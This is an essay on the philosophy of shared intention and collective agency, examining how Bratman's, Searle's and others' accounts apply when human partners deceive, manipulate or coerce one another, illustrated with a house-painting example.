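# Shared intention and collective agency among participants who may deceive one another

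## Acting together, intending together and deceiving: the basic notions

Philosophers of action use the term "shared intention" for whatever makes it true that several people intend to do something together, rather than each intending something similar. The related subject of collective agency concerns the conditions under which a group, such as a company or a court, is an agent in its own right. The standard examples of shared intention are taking a walk, playing a duet and painting a house together, and the participants have no reason to lie to each other. In much real cooperation, though, partners conceal plans, exaggerate their enthusiasm, or agree to things they do not intend to do. It is an open question how much of the theory applies to them.

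John Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (2010, first published in 1990) describes a case that later writers keep returning to. People are sitting in different parts of a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each has an intention that he or she could express as "I am running to the shelter", and each would run whatever the others did. On another day the same people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and the choreography has them all converge on one spot. An onlooker might see exactly the same movements both times, yet only the dancers are doing something together. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, quotes the passage and draws the usual conclusion that, since the people and the movements are the same, the difference must lie in what the people intend, and perhaps in their other attitudes.

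Simpler criteria, such as coordination or a common goal, do not capture the difference. Even people fleeing the rain coordinate to avoid colliding. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, imagines two unsociable people who wash their dishes side by side in a cramped kitchen. They anticipate each other's movements and politely work around them, but each is only doing his own washing-up. A common goal does distinguish criminal accomplices who all aim to break the lift they are in from ordinary commuters, but *Planning for collective agency*, which considers this case, doubts that aiming at a single outcome is enough. An example of Searle's that Ludwig works through supports the doubt. Smith is pouring the ingredients for a hollandaise sauce, and Jones notices and takes the opportunity to stir. Each may want the sauce and count on the other's contribution, but if each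 thinks he is merely taking advantage of what the other happens to be doing, they are not making the sauce together intentionally.

Some philosophers question the appeal to intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* mentions polluters whose combined pollution wrecks an environment that none of them intended to harm. Some philosophers count this as something people do jointly without intending it under any description. Whether the example works depends on whether the polluters act together or the effects of their separate acts merely add up. The same entry notes that philosophers influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe understand intention through intentional action, not as an inner state, so they may resist the idea that the dancers differ from the picnickers "internally". Neither objection does much to weaken the appeal to intention in small cases, where two people know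 they have a job to do.

### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben are repainting a house together. Ana intends to paint on Saturday if she has committed herself to doing so in a way that guides her further planning and rules out incompatible options. She now has to find a ladder by Saturday, and she cannot also plan to spend the day at the coast. She can hope for dry weather but cannot intend it. Her subplan is her more detailed plan for the job, such as buying the paint on Friday and scraping the north wall first. Ben will have his own subplan, which may not fit with hers.

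"Ana and Ben intend to repaint the house" is ambiguous. Butterfill illustrates this with twins who intend to win a race. If the race is a sprint with one winner, the sentence means that each twin intends to win it, so they are rivals. Philosophers call this the distributive reading. If it is a three-legged race, the sentence can mean that the twins have the intention together, which is the collective reading. A shared intention is whatever makes the collective reading true of Ana and Ben. Joint action is what they do together because they share the intention or, on some views, because they follow a common plan. Two contractors who turn up at the same address by mistake and paint opposite sides might get the house painted without any joint action.

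Ben deceives Ana when he intentionally causes her to believe something false, or tries to. He lies when he tells her something he believes to be false to make her believe it, for instance that he has already paid for the paint. He can also deceive her without speaking, by leaving empty paint tins in the hall so that she concludes he has started painting. Keeping quiet is a less clear case. If Ben hopes to buy the house one day and never mentions it, he has concealed a plan, but he has deceived Ana only if he keeps quiet so that she will form or keep a false belief. If he tells her the wrong price because he misread the label, he has misled her unintentionally, so he has not deceived her.

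Neither manipulation nor coercion requires falsehood. Ben manipulates Ana when he steers her choice by playing on a weakness instead of giving her reasons to weigh, for example by bringing up an old favour each time she hesitates over the colour. Everything he says about the favour may be true. He coerces her when he gets her to paint by making a threat that leaves her no acceptable alternative, such as threatening to tell her landlord about the dog. Unlike a deceived partner, a coerced one may fully understand her situation. These are working definitions, since philosophers dispute the boundaries of all these notions, especially manipulation.

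People who share an intention need not have the same reasons for it. Ana may want the house painted so that she can sell it, and Ben so that he can keep living there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable. It also suggests that if someone joins an activity chiefly to gain control over the other participant, that motive may undermine the claim that the activity is shared. So a hidden motive may keep an activity from being shared, but the fact that it is hidden is not enough to show that it does.

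### Why a company is a different case

A group agent is a group that forms judgments and goals of its own and acts on them. Ana and Ben can share an intention without becoming a group agent, and a group agent can have members who do not share an intention.

Suppose Ana and Ben work for a decorating firm that has taken on the house at a loss in order to drive a competitor out of town. Neither of them cares about the competitor, and they may never have heard of it, but they still help to carry out the firm's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which the United States increased research funding in physics in order to win the space race. A graduate student takes the money, works on rocket technology and teaches undergraduates, while thinking about a career and a mortgage. The student is part of the country that had this aim but is not committed to it. Someone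 who shares an intention, by contrast, does seem to be committed to what the participants are doing together.

Ana and Ben can spend a weekend painting a house together without forming a further agent that has its own views about the house. Butterfill borrows from the economist Robert Sugden a test for whether a group has an outlook of its own. It must be possible for every member to prefer, say, wine bars to pubs while the group acts on an objective that ranks pubs above wine bars. List and Pettit, whose theory of group agents is the best known, have in mind organisations that can pass such a test. Two friends painting a house usually have no procedure that could produce such a result.

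The difference matters for deception. The decorating firm could go on pursuing its purpose even if its managers hid that purpose from every painter it employs. But if Ben hides from Ana that he doesn't intend to paint, they have no shared intention to paint. The house-painting model is also limited in scale. Shapiro complains that accounts built on duets and house painting cannot explain what he calls massively shared agency, and Wikipedia is one of his examples.

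### Whose intention is it?

Butterfill sorts theories of shared intention into three strategies according to who has the intention. On the plural subject strategy, a single intention belongs to both Ana and Ben, much as siblings have a parent in common, and to no third party. On the aggregate subject strategy, the intention belongs to a group made up of Ana and Ben but distinct from them, just as a human barrier of protestors is distinct from its members, since one can leave and a newcomer can step in. On the reductive strategy, Ana and Ben have only their own ordinary intentions, and sharing consists in how these and their other attitudes fit together. Michael Bratman has developed this strategy furthest. In *Planning theory of acting together*, he argues that the capacity to organise one's own activities over time, with certain further elements, suffices for acting together on a small scale.

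Philosophers usually treat these accounts as competitors. Butterfill argues that each is right about some cases, because people could follow any of them as a recipe. Two people facing a pile of dirty dishes might decide to regard themselves as the plural subject of an intention to wash up, and with practice they might hardly need to think about it. He concedes that if every coherent recipe counts, researchers do not agree on what their theories are about. His argument also implies, though he does not pursue this, that both people have to follow the recipe, so if Ben only pretends to, Ana is following it alone. On the plural version, both people take themselves to have the one intention, and on the aggregate version, both ascribe the same preferences to the group and choose their own actions accordingly.

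Searle's own view does not fit neatly under any of the three. He holds that each dancer has a we-intention, an individual's intention of the form "we are doing this", and that the dancer's intention to run to a particular spot derives from it. The we-intention is in one person's head, so Searle needs no group mind. He also thinks it is a basic kind of intention, which no set of ordinary "I intend" states can amount to, even combined with beliefs about what the others intend. His main argument is a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. The graduates of a business school have all learned from Adam Smith that selfish conduct benefits everyone. Each intends to pursue his own interests and thereby do his part in helping humanity, and each may believe that the rest intend the same. That appears to satisfy an earlier reductive analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo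 Miller, yet the graduates do not act collectively. Searle thinks they lack cooperation, and writing "our cooperating" into the content of each graduate's intention would presuppose the notion that needs explaining.

Ludwig is not persuaded that this takes a special kind of intention. When a stranger joins someone who is already pushing a car, the first person forms new beliefs and now intends to push it with the stranger. Ludwig finds it hard to believe that the intending itself has changed in kind, and would place the difference in what the person intends.

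### The victim of a sham partner

Searle also requires that what a person intends not depend on whether she has the facts right, which matters a good deal for deception. He accepts the consequence that a brain in a vat, fed with illusions, could have a we-intention. In a more ordinary case, someone runs up to help push a stalled car and thinks "we are pushing the car", but the supposed partner is only stretching his calves before a run.

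Suppose that Ben never meant to paint and went along with the plan so that he could get the money for the materials. On Searle's account, Ana has the same we-intention she would have with an honest partner, and it explains why she scrapes her half of the walls, leaves him the other half and keeps the ladder free for him. But nobody shares her intention. *Overcoming the ‘Cartesian Brainwash’* (Schmid 2009) reports that Searle admits this is a peculiar sort of mistake, because it violates the Cartesian assumption that people cannot be wrong about their own intentions. Ana is wrong both about Ben and about what she is doing, since she would say "we are repainting the house" when she is working alone.

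Meijers, in *Social Reality, Relations and Searle's Ontological Individualism*, finds a solitary we-intention unintelligible. He distinguishes "I intend that we paint", which one person can have, from "we intend to paint", which in his view requires an actual "we". On that view Ana has at most an intention of her own about the two of them. The disagreement is over how to describe Ana's state of mind, and neither side has to say that she and Ben share an intention. Searle's description has the advantage of explaining why she behaves exactly as the partner of an honest man would.

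Schmid argues that Ana and Ben can have matching we-intentions without sharing an intention. In his example, Ann and Beth are looking at a Matisse together in a museum when an evil scientist puts Ann's brain in a vat and feeds it the impression that nothing has changed. Ann still has her intention, but she no longer shares it with Beth, who has run for help. Then the scientist catches Beth and does the same to her in a separate vat. Their intentions now match, but it is implausible that they became shared again the moment he switched on the second computer. Ludwig gives a similar case without brains in vats. Three inmates of separate institutions each dream of an angel who enlists them, with unknown partners, to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge. They escape, plant their explosives without ever meeting, and bring the bridge down between them at about the same hour. Intuitively, they did not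 blow it up together intentionally.

So there must be some real connection between the partners, and Searle says little about what it is. Meijers looks for it in agreement, which gives each party claims on the other, and he stresses that agreeing differs from seeming to agree. Schmid thinks the connection can be looser. He describes two friends who regard their Sunday museum visits as a common enterprise, although either may stay away without owing the other an explanation. They have no agreement, but it still makes a difference whether one of them really shares the intention or only believes she does. He also remarks that people can share an intention while being deluded about a great deal, so Ana's false belief about Ben cannot by itself settle whether they share one.

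The theories that do describe the connection require the partners to have intentions or knowledge about each other, or to make a commitment involving each other. Bratman requires intentions that refer to one another and common knowledge of them, which means roughly that each partner knows of the intentions, knows that the other knows, and so on. Margaret Gilbert requires a joint commitment, which the parties create together and neither can cancel alone. Deception can undermine one of these conditions without affecting the others. Ben might openly give Ana his word without intending to paint. He might intend to paint with her but pretend to be wavering so that she takes on more of the work, in which case both have the intention but she does not know that he has it. Or he might intend to paint, and she might know it, but her own agreement might rest on his lie about who owns the house. Almost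 any theory excludes the sham partner, but these three cases are harder to classify, and the theories may classify them differently.

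## Interlocking intentions and meshing subplans

Michael Bratman's account divides shared intention into separate conditions, so we can ask whether a deceptive partner meets each one. He has revised the list several times since his first paper on the subject in 1992, and has also changed what he claims for it.

The account covers only modest sociality, the term *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) uses for small-scale shared activity in which no participant has authority over another. This includes two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. It includes Ana and Ben as long as neither is the other's boss.

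The same paper, published in 2009, starts with two friends walking down Fifth Avenue together while a stranger walks beside them at the same speed. Like the dishwashers in the cramped kitchen, all three avoid bumping into one another. All three may also know what is going on, and each may be doing the best he can for himself given what the others are doing, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Bratman attributes the difference between the friends and the stranger to an intention that only the friends share, which he tries to build out of each friend's ordinary intentions.

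Ana's intention to paint on Saturday rules out a trip to the coast that day. A belief or a desire would not rule it out in the same way, because she could simply revise the belief, and people often want things they know they cannot have together. Bratman thinks a shared intention plays a similar role between people by coordinating their actions and plans and giving them a framework for bargaining over the details. He asks what each person must intend, and in what circumstances, for a shared intention to play this role.

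### Intending that we act

Bratman starts with Ana and Ben each intending that the two of them paint the house. It is not enough for each to intend to do a share of the painting while expecting the other to do the rest. The stranger on Fifth Avenue expects all three walkers to continue down the street, but he might also be looking for a way to delay the friends without touching them. He is not aiming for the three of them to get down the street, so he need not look for ways to bring that about or drop plans that would prevent it.

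To avoid explaining shared intention in terms of itself, Bratman describes the intended activity in a thin sense that doesn't imply a shared intention. The two contractors who paint opposite sides of a house by mistake have painted it together in this sense, though they share no intention, and Ana and Ben need only have this sense in mind. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, finds the demand for a neutral description somewhat superfluous, but without it Bratman would be assuming what he set out to explain. Some activities, such as having a conversation, are hard to describe this neutrally. For these, Bratman borrows Christopher Kutz's suggestion that once people can share intentions in simple cases, they can use the idea of sharing in the content of more complicated intentions.

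Shared intention also raises a problem about control. Ana can intend to paint, but Ben decides whether he paints, so it is unclear how she can intend that they both paint. Bratman replies that their intentions depend on each other. Suppose Ana knows that Ben will stick to the plan if and only if she does. Then by sticking to it, she partly settles that they will both paint. Ben still controls his own intention, and he can rely on Ana in the same way.

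In lecture slides that use house painting as their example, Bratman (2014) gives three possible sources of this dependence. The activity may be worth doing only together, as for Romeo and Juliet; it may be feasible only together, as when people move a piano; or the partners may have given each other assurances that create obligations. Ana and Ben are like the piano movers, because neither can put up their long ladder alone.

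### The man with the trunk

Suppose a gangster intends that he and a rival go to San Francisco together, and plans to throw the rival into the trunk of his car. Bratman calls this the "mafia sense" of going somewhere together. The two men would not share an intention even if the rival had the same plan for him. In the 2009 paper, two people each intend that they go for a walk, and each plans to make this happen by twisting the other's arm. Both meet the condition that each intend that they act.

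The condition can also be too weak when nobody uses force. Ludwig (2015), in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, describes four neighbours whose flats open onto a courtyard. Each has picked the national anthem as an audition piece and knows that the other three will be practising it at six o'clock with the windows open, but does not know that they know the same about him. Each decides to sing along, and so intends that the four of them sing the anthem together. At six o'clock they do, but they do not sing it together intentionally, because none of them had a plan that treated the others as sharing it.

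Bratman therefore requires each person to intend that the activity come about partly through the other's intention in favour of it. He calls such intentions interlocking. Ana intends for Ben's intention that they paint together to help get the house painted, and Ben intends the same for hers. The gangster has no such intention, since his plan would work just as well if his rival did not want to go anywhere.

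Expecting the other's intention to play its part is not enough to satisfy this condition. Bratman imagines a version of the stranger who would prefer to push you along the street but is not strong enough. This stranger expects you to walk because you intend to, and he accepts this, but he does not intend your intention to have that effect.

### Subplans that mesh

Two people with interlocking intentions may still have incompatible plans for carrying them out. Suppose Ana plans for her and Ben to paint the whole house red, Ben plans for them to paint it blue, and neither will give way. Each intends that they paint the house and relies on the other's intention to paint it. In the 2009 paper, Bratman gives the example of a trip to New York. You intend to drive, and I intend to trick you into taking the train. Unlike the gangster, I am relying on your intention that we go to New York, but I mean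 to bypass your plan for how we get there.

The further requirement is that each intend the activity to proceed by way of subplans that mesh. *Shared Intention*, Bratman's paper of 1993, states the resulting conditions compactly, and *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, a set of course notes, reproduces them. With J standing for any activity, and Ana and Ben as the participants, they amount to this:

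1. (a) Ana intends that they J, and (b) Ben intends that they J.
2. Ana intends that they J because of, and in accordance with, the intentions in 1a and 1b and meshing subplans of those intentions. Ben intends the same.
3. Ana and Ben have common knowledge of 1 and 2.

Each person's intention in line 2 refers to both intentions in line 1, including his or her own. If a charity painted the house before they started, neither Ana nor Ben would have got what they intended, even if both were delighted with the result.

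Bratman's 2014 book defines subplans as meshing when it is possible to carry out all of them successfully together. They need not be identical. Ana may plan to scrape the north wall on Friday while Ben plans to collect the brushes, and neither has to know the details of the other's plan. Their tastes in colour can also differ, since Ana's plan for red walls meshes with Ben's plan for blue window frames.

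Bratman requires each participant to intend that their subplans mesh, but the subplans need not mesh yet. When Ana and Ben agree to paint the house, she may plan to paint it all red and he all blue. If each intends their subplans to mesh, each must resolve the disagreement to keep his or her own plans consistent. They will probably bargain, and one may give way, or they may toss a coin. If each intends only to get his or her own colour, their intentions give them no reason to reach a settlement. Two painters who both happen to choose blue have subplans that mesh on colour, but neither need intend them to mesh.

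Few people who paint a house together seem to have such elaborate intentions in mind. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, replies that the conscious intention may be as simple as "we do this together". The rest can lie in dispositions, such as being ready to adjust to a partner's plans and being annoyed with oneself for failing to. That seems right about Ana, who would move her ladder to let Ben reach the window without first thinking about whether their subplans are compatible.

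It is harder to say how much of the plans must mesh. In the 2014 book, each participant intends the subplans to mesh "all the way down", so that they are compatible in every detail. Ludwig thinks ordinary partners rarely need this much. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. They misunderstand each other, and Jake starts further round than Sue expects. Each paints until they reach the place where the other began. Their subplans do not fully mesh, but it is natural to say that they painted the house together intentionally and did what they had intended to do.

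Ludwig considers requiring only that neither partner have a subplan aimed at subverting the other's contribution. He rejects this as too strong, because a jealous brother might secretly spoil a little of his sister's work so that she does not outshine him, while making sure the job succeeds. Ludwig thinks the two are still doing the job together. But it is not enough that some of the subplans mesh. He imagines two Miami gangsters from rival families, each with orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each plans to lure the other to the same deserted lot and put him in the trunk, and each knows of the other's plan. Their subplans mesh until they arrive at the lot, but they do not share an intention to go to New York.

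Ludwig suggests, without drawing a precise boundary, that participants must intend to be "on the same page" about their roles when they act, within some margin of error. The case of the jealous brother makes this condition hard to apply, because he and his sister are not quite on the same page about what he is doing. The case still suggests that one partner can deceive the other about part of the work and remain a partner.

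### Responding to a partner and helping

Ana and Ben could have all these intentions and still fail to act on them together. Suppose the landlord separately orders each of them to paint half of the house, and each obeys without attending to the other. The house gets painted, but their shared intention to paint it has little to do with that. Bratman's connection condition excludes such cases. It requires the shared intention to lead to the action through mutual responsiveness, which means that each participant adjusts to the other in ways that keep the joint activity on course.

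Bratman distinguishes responsiveness in planning from responsiveness in action. If Ben tells Ana that the paint will come on Friday, and she moves the scraping up to Thursday, she is responding to his plans. If she notices on Saturday that he has no wall left to paint on his side and shifts her ladder to make room, she is responding to what he does. Szigeti's *Review of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Agency* gives the example of moving a sofa, where it is not enough to lift one end and wait for the other person to lift the other.

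People can also be very responsive to each other without acting together. Two soldiers fighting to the death each watch the other's every movement and react at once, but neither is trying to keep a joint activity going. When people act together, their adjustments serve the activity they both intend, such as painting the house.

Bratman's 1992 paper, *Shared Cooperative Activity*, deals with a more demanding kind of joint action. As Hoffman summarises it, shared cooperative activity involves mutual responsiveness, a commitment to the joint activity and a commitment to mutual support. In the version of the unhelpful singers example that Ludwig retells, two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue, sing a duet. Each sings properly and intends that they sing it, but neither intends to help if the other falters. They sing together intentionally, but their duet is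 not a shared cooperative activity because they lack the commitment to mutual support.

By 2009 Bratman was explaining why people who share an intention would normally help each other. Ana intends that they both paint, so Ben's contribution is part of what she intends. If he cannot reach the gutter unless she steadies the ladder, steadying it is a means to her own end, and it would be irrational for her to intend that end but refuse a means that takes little effort. Bratman allows for exceptions. A participant who is certain that the other will need no help, and who would find any help too burdensome, could have interlocking intentions and intend mesh without being disposed to help at all. Bratman calls these attenuated cases of intending the joint activity. The singers are easiest to understand in this way. If one of them would let the duet collapse when a nod at the right moment would save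 it, we have reason to doubt that she ever intended that they both sing it.

The 1992 paper also requires that neither participant coerce the other's intention, which is a separate demand from interlock. The gangster who throws his rival in the trunk makes the rival's intention irrelevant, but someone who gets Ana to paint by threatening to tell her landlord about the dog relies on her forming the intention. Her intention and his may interlock, their subplans may mesh, and she may respond to him skilfully. Their painting is hardly cooperative, but it may still be a joint action. The 2009 paper accepts this, and mentions coerced participation among the cases in which people can plausibly act together without owing each other anything.

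### The conditions in the 2014 book

Ludwig sets out the conditions of *Shared Agency* under five letters. In slightly simpler words, they are:

- A. Intention: each participant intends that they J. Each intends that they do so by way of both participants' intentions and by way of mutual responsiveness in subplan and action, and therefore by way of subplans that mesh.
- B. Belief: each believes that if both intentions persist, they will J in that way. Each also believes that each intention will persist only if the other does.
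- C. Interdependence: the intentions really do depend on each other for their persistence.
- D. Common knowledge: the participants have common knowledge of A to D.
- E. Mutual responsiveness: the shared intention leads them to J through responsiveness, out in the open, that tracks the end they both intend.

A to D are conditions for having a shared intention, and E concerns carrying it out. The slides from Bratman's lecture the same year present much the same material as five "building blocks", but have no separate entry for belief.

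The most important change to the content of the intentions concerns mesh. In the earlier versions, Bratman directly requires each participant to intend that their subplans mesh. In the book, he derives this requirement from the participants' intention to keep adjusting their subplans to each other, since people who intend this thereby intend that the subplans fit. Ludwig objects that some joint actions leave no room for adjustment. Saboteurs may agree not to contact one another during a mission, to reduce the risk of discovery. They cannot respond to one another once they have set out, but their subplans must still mesh, so Ludwig would restore mesh as a basic requirement. The example is persuasive evidence that participants need not respond to one another during the mission, though the saboteurs may well have adjusted their plans to one another while drawing them up.

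*Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* dates another addition, the interdependence of the intentions, to 1997. The 2009 paper listed the disposition to help separately, but in 2014 Bratman treats helping as what the other conditions will normally lead rational people to do. The ban on coercion belongs to shared cooperative activity, and Ludwig's list of conditions for shared intention includes no equivalent.

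Ludwig also doubts that the list needs to be so long. Imagine a group with a great deal at stake whose members have all the intentions in A but little confidence of success. They lack common knowledge, and each would keep their intentions whatever the others did. Suppose they succeed exactly as they intended. If they acted together intentionally, A was enough, and if they did not, Ludwig finds it hard to see how adding B, C and D would have helped. A sufficient condition can always be made longer, for instance by requiring everyone to wear an orange hat. He grants that B, C and D, unlike the hats, help to keep the intentions stable.

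Bratman could reply to the second half of this argument that if the group's members had known of one another's intentions, they could have planned together, and their success might have depended less on luck. But the first half is hard to reject, because people do sometimes carry out a desperate plan together with little idea whether the others will persist. If Ludwig is right, partners might still share an intention when a deception affects only what they believe or know about each other.

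### Ana and Ben as honest partners

Suppose that Ana and Ben have talked frankly about painting the house together, and neither has anything to hide about it. She would like it red, he would like it blue, and neither can put up the ladder alone. The table shows how all of Bratman's conditions apply to this case, including those he later dropped or derived from others.

| Condition | Ana and Ben | A case that fails it | Bratman's versions |
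|---|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they act | Ana intends that she and Ben paint the house. Ben intends this too. | The stranger on Fifth Avenue, who only expects the friends to keep walking | All |
| Interlock | Each intends that they paint partly by way of the other's intention. | The gangster with the trunk | All |
| Intended mesh | Each intends that they find compatible subplans. They settle on red walls and blue window frames. | Painters who each insist on their own colour for the whole house | All; in 2014 it follows from intended responsiveness |
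| Responsiveness in planning | Ben arranges for the paint to come on Friday, so Ana moves the scraping to Thursday. | Painters who each follow the landlord's orders and ignore the other's plans | 1992, 2009, 2014 |
| Responsiveness in action | Ana moves her ladder when Ben needs to reach the window. | Soldiers who react to each other only in order to kill | 1992, 2009, 2014 |
| Mutual support | Each would steady the ladder for the other. | The unhelpful singers | 1992, 2009; in 2014 a normal result of the other conditions |
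| Interdependence | Each would give up the plan if the other did, because the ladder needs two people. | A partner who would hold on to the plan even if the other gave it up | From 1997 |
| Belief | Each expects the job to get done if both stick to the plan, and believes that their intentions depend on each other. | A partner who thinks the other will carry on regardless | A separate condition in 2014 |
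| Common knowledge | All of this is out in the open between them. | Ludwig's neighbours in the courtyard | All |
| No coercion | Neither has threatened the other. | Someone who paints only because of a threat about the dog | 1992 |

Because they meet the conditions, the rationality each needs as an individual planner is enough to keep them working together. Ana would be inconsistent if she took the ladder home on Friday night when Ben needs it on Saturday, because that would frustrate something she intends. If Ben has forgotten to buy masking tape, the gap in his plan is also a gap in hers. Neither has to promise anything, though people who plan a weekend's work together usually do. Bratman regards the moral obligations that such promises create as common but not essential.

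### What a failed condition proves

Bratman calls his approach a "strategy of sufficiency". He claims that people who meet the conditions share an intention, and that they will normally act on it together if they plan rationally. He does not claim that everyone who shares an intention meets the conditions. His 1992 paper made the stronger claim that its conditions were individually necessary as well as jointly sufficient. According to *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, he withdrew that claim in 1997 and allowed that shared intention might be "multiply realizable", meaning that different arrangements of attitudes could each constitute a shared intention.

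The weaker claim is enough for Bratman's main purpose, which is to show, against Searle and Gilbert, that small groups can act together without a special kind of intention or a basic kind of joint commitment. For that, he needs only one set of ordinary attitudes that is sufficient for acting together. The weaker claim also explains why he can require subplans to mesh in every detail without denying that Sue and Jake painted their house together.

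Bratman's theory gives sufficient conditions for shared intention, which limits what anyone can conclude from it about a deceiver. Suppose Ben tricks Ana about the colour of the paint and so fails the condition on mesh. It does not follow that they have no shared intention to paint the house, because they might share one through some arrangement of attitudes that Bratman has not described. To conclude that they have none, one must also argue that mesh is necessary for shared intention.

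Deceivers who meet all the conditions are easier to classify. If Ben lies to Ana about his age but satisfies every condition with regard to the painting, the theory implies that they share an intention to paint, because none of the conditions concerns his age. Bratman's conditions can therefore show that some deceptions are compatible with a shared intention, but showing that a deception is incompatible with one requires a further premise.

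Bratman does not always observe this limit. He says that the absence of interlocking intentions is "one reason why" the two arm-twisters have no shared intention to walk together. He is surely right that they have none, but failing to meet sufficient conditions does not show this. A better argument starts from the function of shared intention. Each arm-twister means to move the other by force, so neither has any use for the other's plans and they have nothing to bargain about. Their case therefore cannot count as sharing an intention.

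The traveller who tricks his friend onto the train is harder to rule out in this way. The two may have chosen the date together, booked a hotel and divided the packing, with each one's plans guiding the other's equally. He used a trick instead of bargaining only on the choice between car and train. On Bratman's conditions he fails to intend that their subplans mesh, but the two still have much of the coordination that a shared intention is supposed to provide.

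## Common knowledge, belief and reliance between partners

Every version of Bratman's list requires the partners to have common knowledge of their intentions. A deceiver seems almost certain to fail this condition, since he keeps something from his partner. How much that matters depends on whether partners need common knowledge, and several philosophers have argued that they do not.

People can all know the same thing without having common knowledge of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arriving for a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. Once one of them says so openly, each also knows that the others know, and knows that they know this about one another. If E stands for "everyone in the group knows that", then p is common knowledge when everything in an endless list is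 true:

E p, E E p, E E E p, and so on.

Common belief has the same structure, with "believes" in place of "knows". Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) define it exactly in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, using a model of all the courses events might take. An agent believes p at a given moment if p is true in every situation the agent then considers possible. A group has a common belief in p if everyone in the group believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end.

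A common belief can be false, unlike common knowledge, because people can know only what is true. If the landlord lies to both Ana and Ben about lead in the old paint, they may have a false common belief that the walls are safe to scrape. Ben cannot create a common belief by lying to Ana himself, because both of them would have to believe the lie, and he does not. Schönherr (2018), in *Lucky joint action*, points out that someone who believes that p is a common belief can be wrong about that, which is impossible for someone who knows that p is common knowledge. Ana may therefore think that she and Ben believe all the same things about their plan when only she believes them.

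### Out in the open

Bratman wants partners' intentions to be "out in the open" because they are meant to plan and bargain around them. Ana has to know about Ben's intention to plan around it. Since each will stick to the plan only if the other does, she also has to consider what Ben expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she intends.

Schönherr shows how two willing partners can fail to act together because one is wrong about what the other believes. In the example, you and I each intend that we build a house of cards, and each of us knows that the other intends it. But I wrongly believe that you think I want to play blackjack. I conclude that you won't start building with me, so I have no reason to start either.

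A hidden intention can break the chain of knowledge at different points. If Ben means to paint but pretends to be undecided, Ana does not know what he intends, so the chain breaks at the first step. If she then finds his shopping list and realises that he means to paint, they both know it, but he does not know that she knows. If he was watching through the window when she found the list, he knows that she knows, but she does not know that he saw her find it. They lack common knowledge of his intention in all three situations, although they know much more in the last than in the first.

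### The broken hairdryer

People sometimes arrange such a gap on purpose. *Communication and shared information* (Jankovic 2013) discusses a version of P. F. Strawson's example. Mary wants Peter to mend her hairdryer but does not want to risk a refusal, so she leaves the broken pieces lying about as if she were repairing it herself. She means him to see through this and realise that she wants his help, but not to realise that she was counting on him to see through it.

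If the plan works, Peter finds out what Mary wants, as she intended, and mends the hairdryer. Mary has not asked him for anything, although this looks like successful communication. Peter had no request to turn down, and if he mentions the matter later, she can truthfully say she never made one.

Strawson was criticising Paul Grice's analysis of communication, on which a speaker intends to produce a response in her audience, intends the audience to recognise this intention, and intends the recognition to bring about the response. Mary has all three intentions. Grice could add that Peter must also recognise her further intentions, but in a modified example Mary could hide an intention one level higher, and no finite number of additions would exclude every such case.

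Jankovic argues against requiring a speaker to intend that her intention become common knowledge. The requirement would exclude Mary, who has no such intention, but it would also exclude far too much else. Suppose two allied generals can win only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only through a messenger who may not get through. Every message that arrives triggers a confirmation, which may also be lost. If the first general hears nothing back, either his message or the confirmation was lost. If e is the chance of losing any one message, the probability that the original was lost is 1/(2 − e), which is always more than one half. He therefore does not know that the second general knows the time of the attack. Further confirmations leave the same doubt about the last message sent, so the time never becomes common knowledge. Yet if the first message arrived, the first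 general has clearly told the second when he means to attack.

So the lack of common knowledge is not what is wrong with Mary's conduct. The generals lack it because their messenger is unreliable, whereas Mary sets out to give Peter a false picture of what she is doing. Jankovic's explanation is that speaker and hearer engage in a joint activity in which the speaker must intend their subplans to mesh, and Mary does not intend this. Jankovic gives a similar example about two neighbours and some green paint, adapted here to Ana and Ben. Ana wants the house green. She knows that Ben is watching from the balcony, but he does not know that she knows. She pours green paint into a bucket below him as if in secret. He decides that the colour must mean a great deal to her, takes pity on her, and starts painting the walls green without telling her what he saw. They now want the same colour, but if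 Ben runs out of paint he will need a pretext to ask her for more. On Jankovic's view they do not share an intention to paint the house green.

### Blomberg's case against the condition

The generals show that people can communicate without common knowledge. Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, argues that they can also act together intentionally without it. He complains that most reductive accounts require common knowledge without defending the requirement. He thinks people can be jointly responsible for what they do, and treat one another as partners rather than tools, without common knowledge. He considers three arguments for the requirement and thinks two fail. The third, he thinks, is intuitively compelling but has premises that a reductionist like Bratman cannot use.

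In an example that Schönherr quotes, Hector and Celia each intend that they build a tower of blocks. Hector wrongly believes that Celia thinks he only wants to cover the top of each block she puts down, so they have no common knowledge of their intentions. But putting blocks on top of hers is also how the tower gets built. Hector can expect Celia to carry on whatever she thinks he is doing, so he carries on too, and they build the tower together.

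Schönherr accepts the example but limits what it proves. If Hector thought that Celia wanted to play racing cars with the blocks, he could not rationally go on intending that they build a tower. He may be wrong about what Celia believes, but he still needs some assurance that her intentions fit with his.

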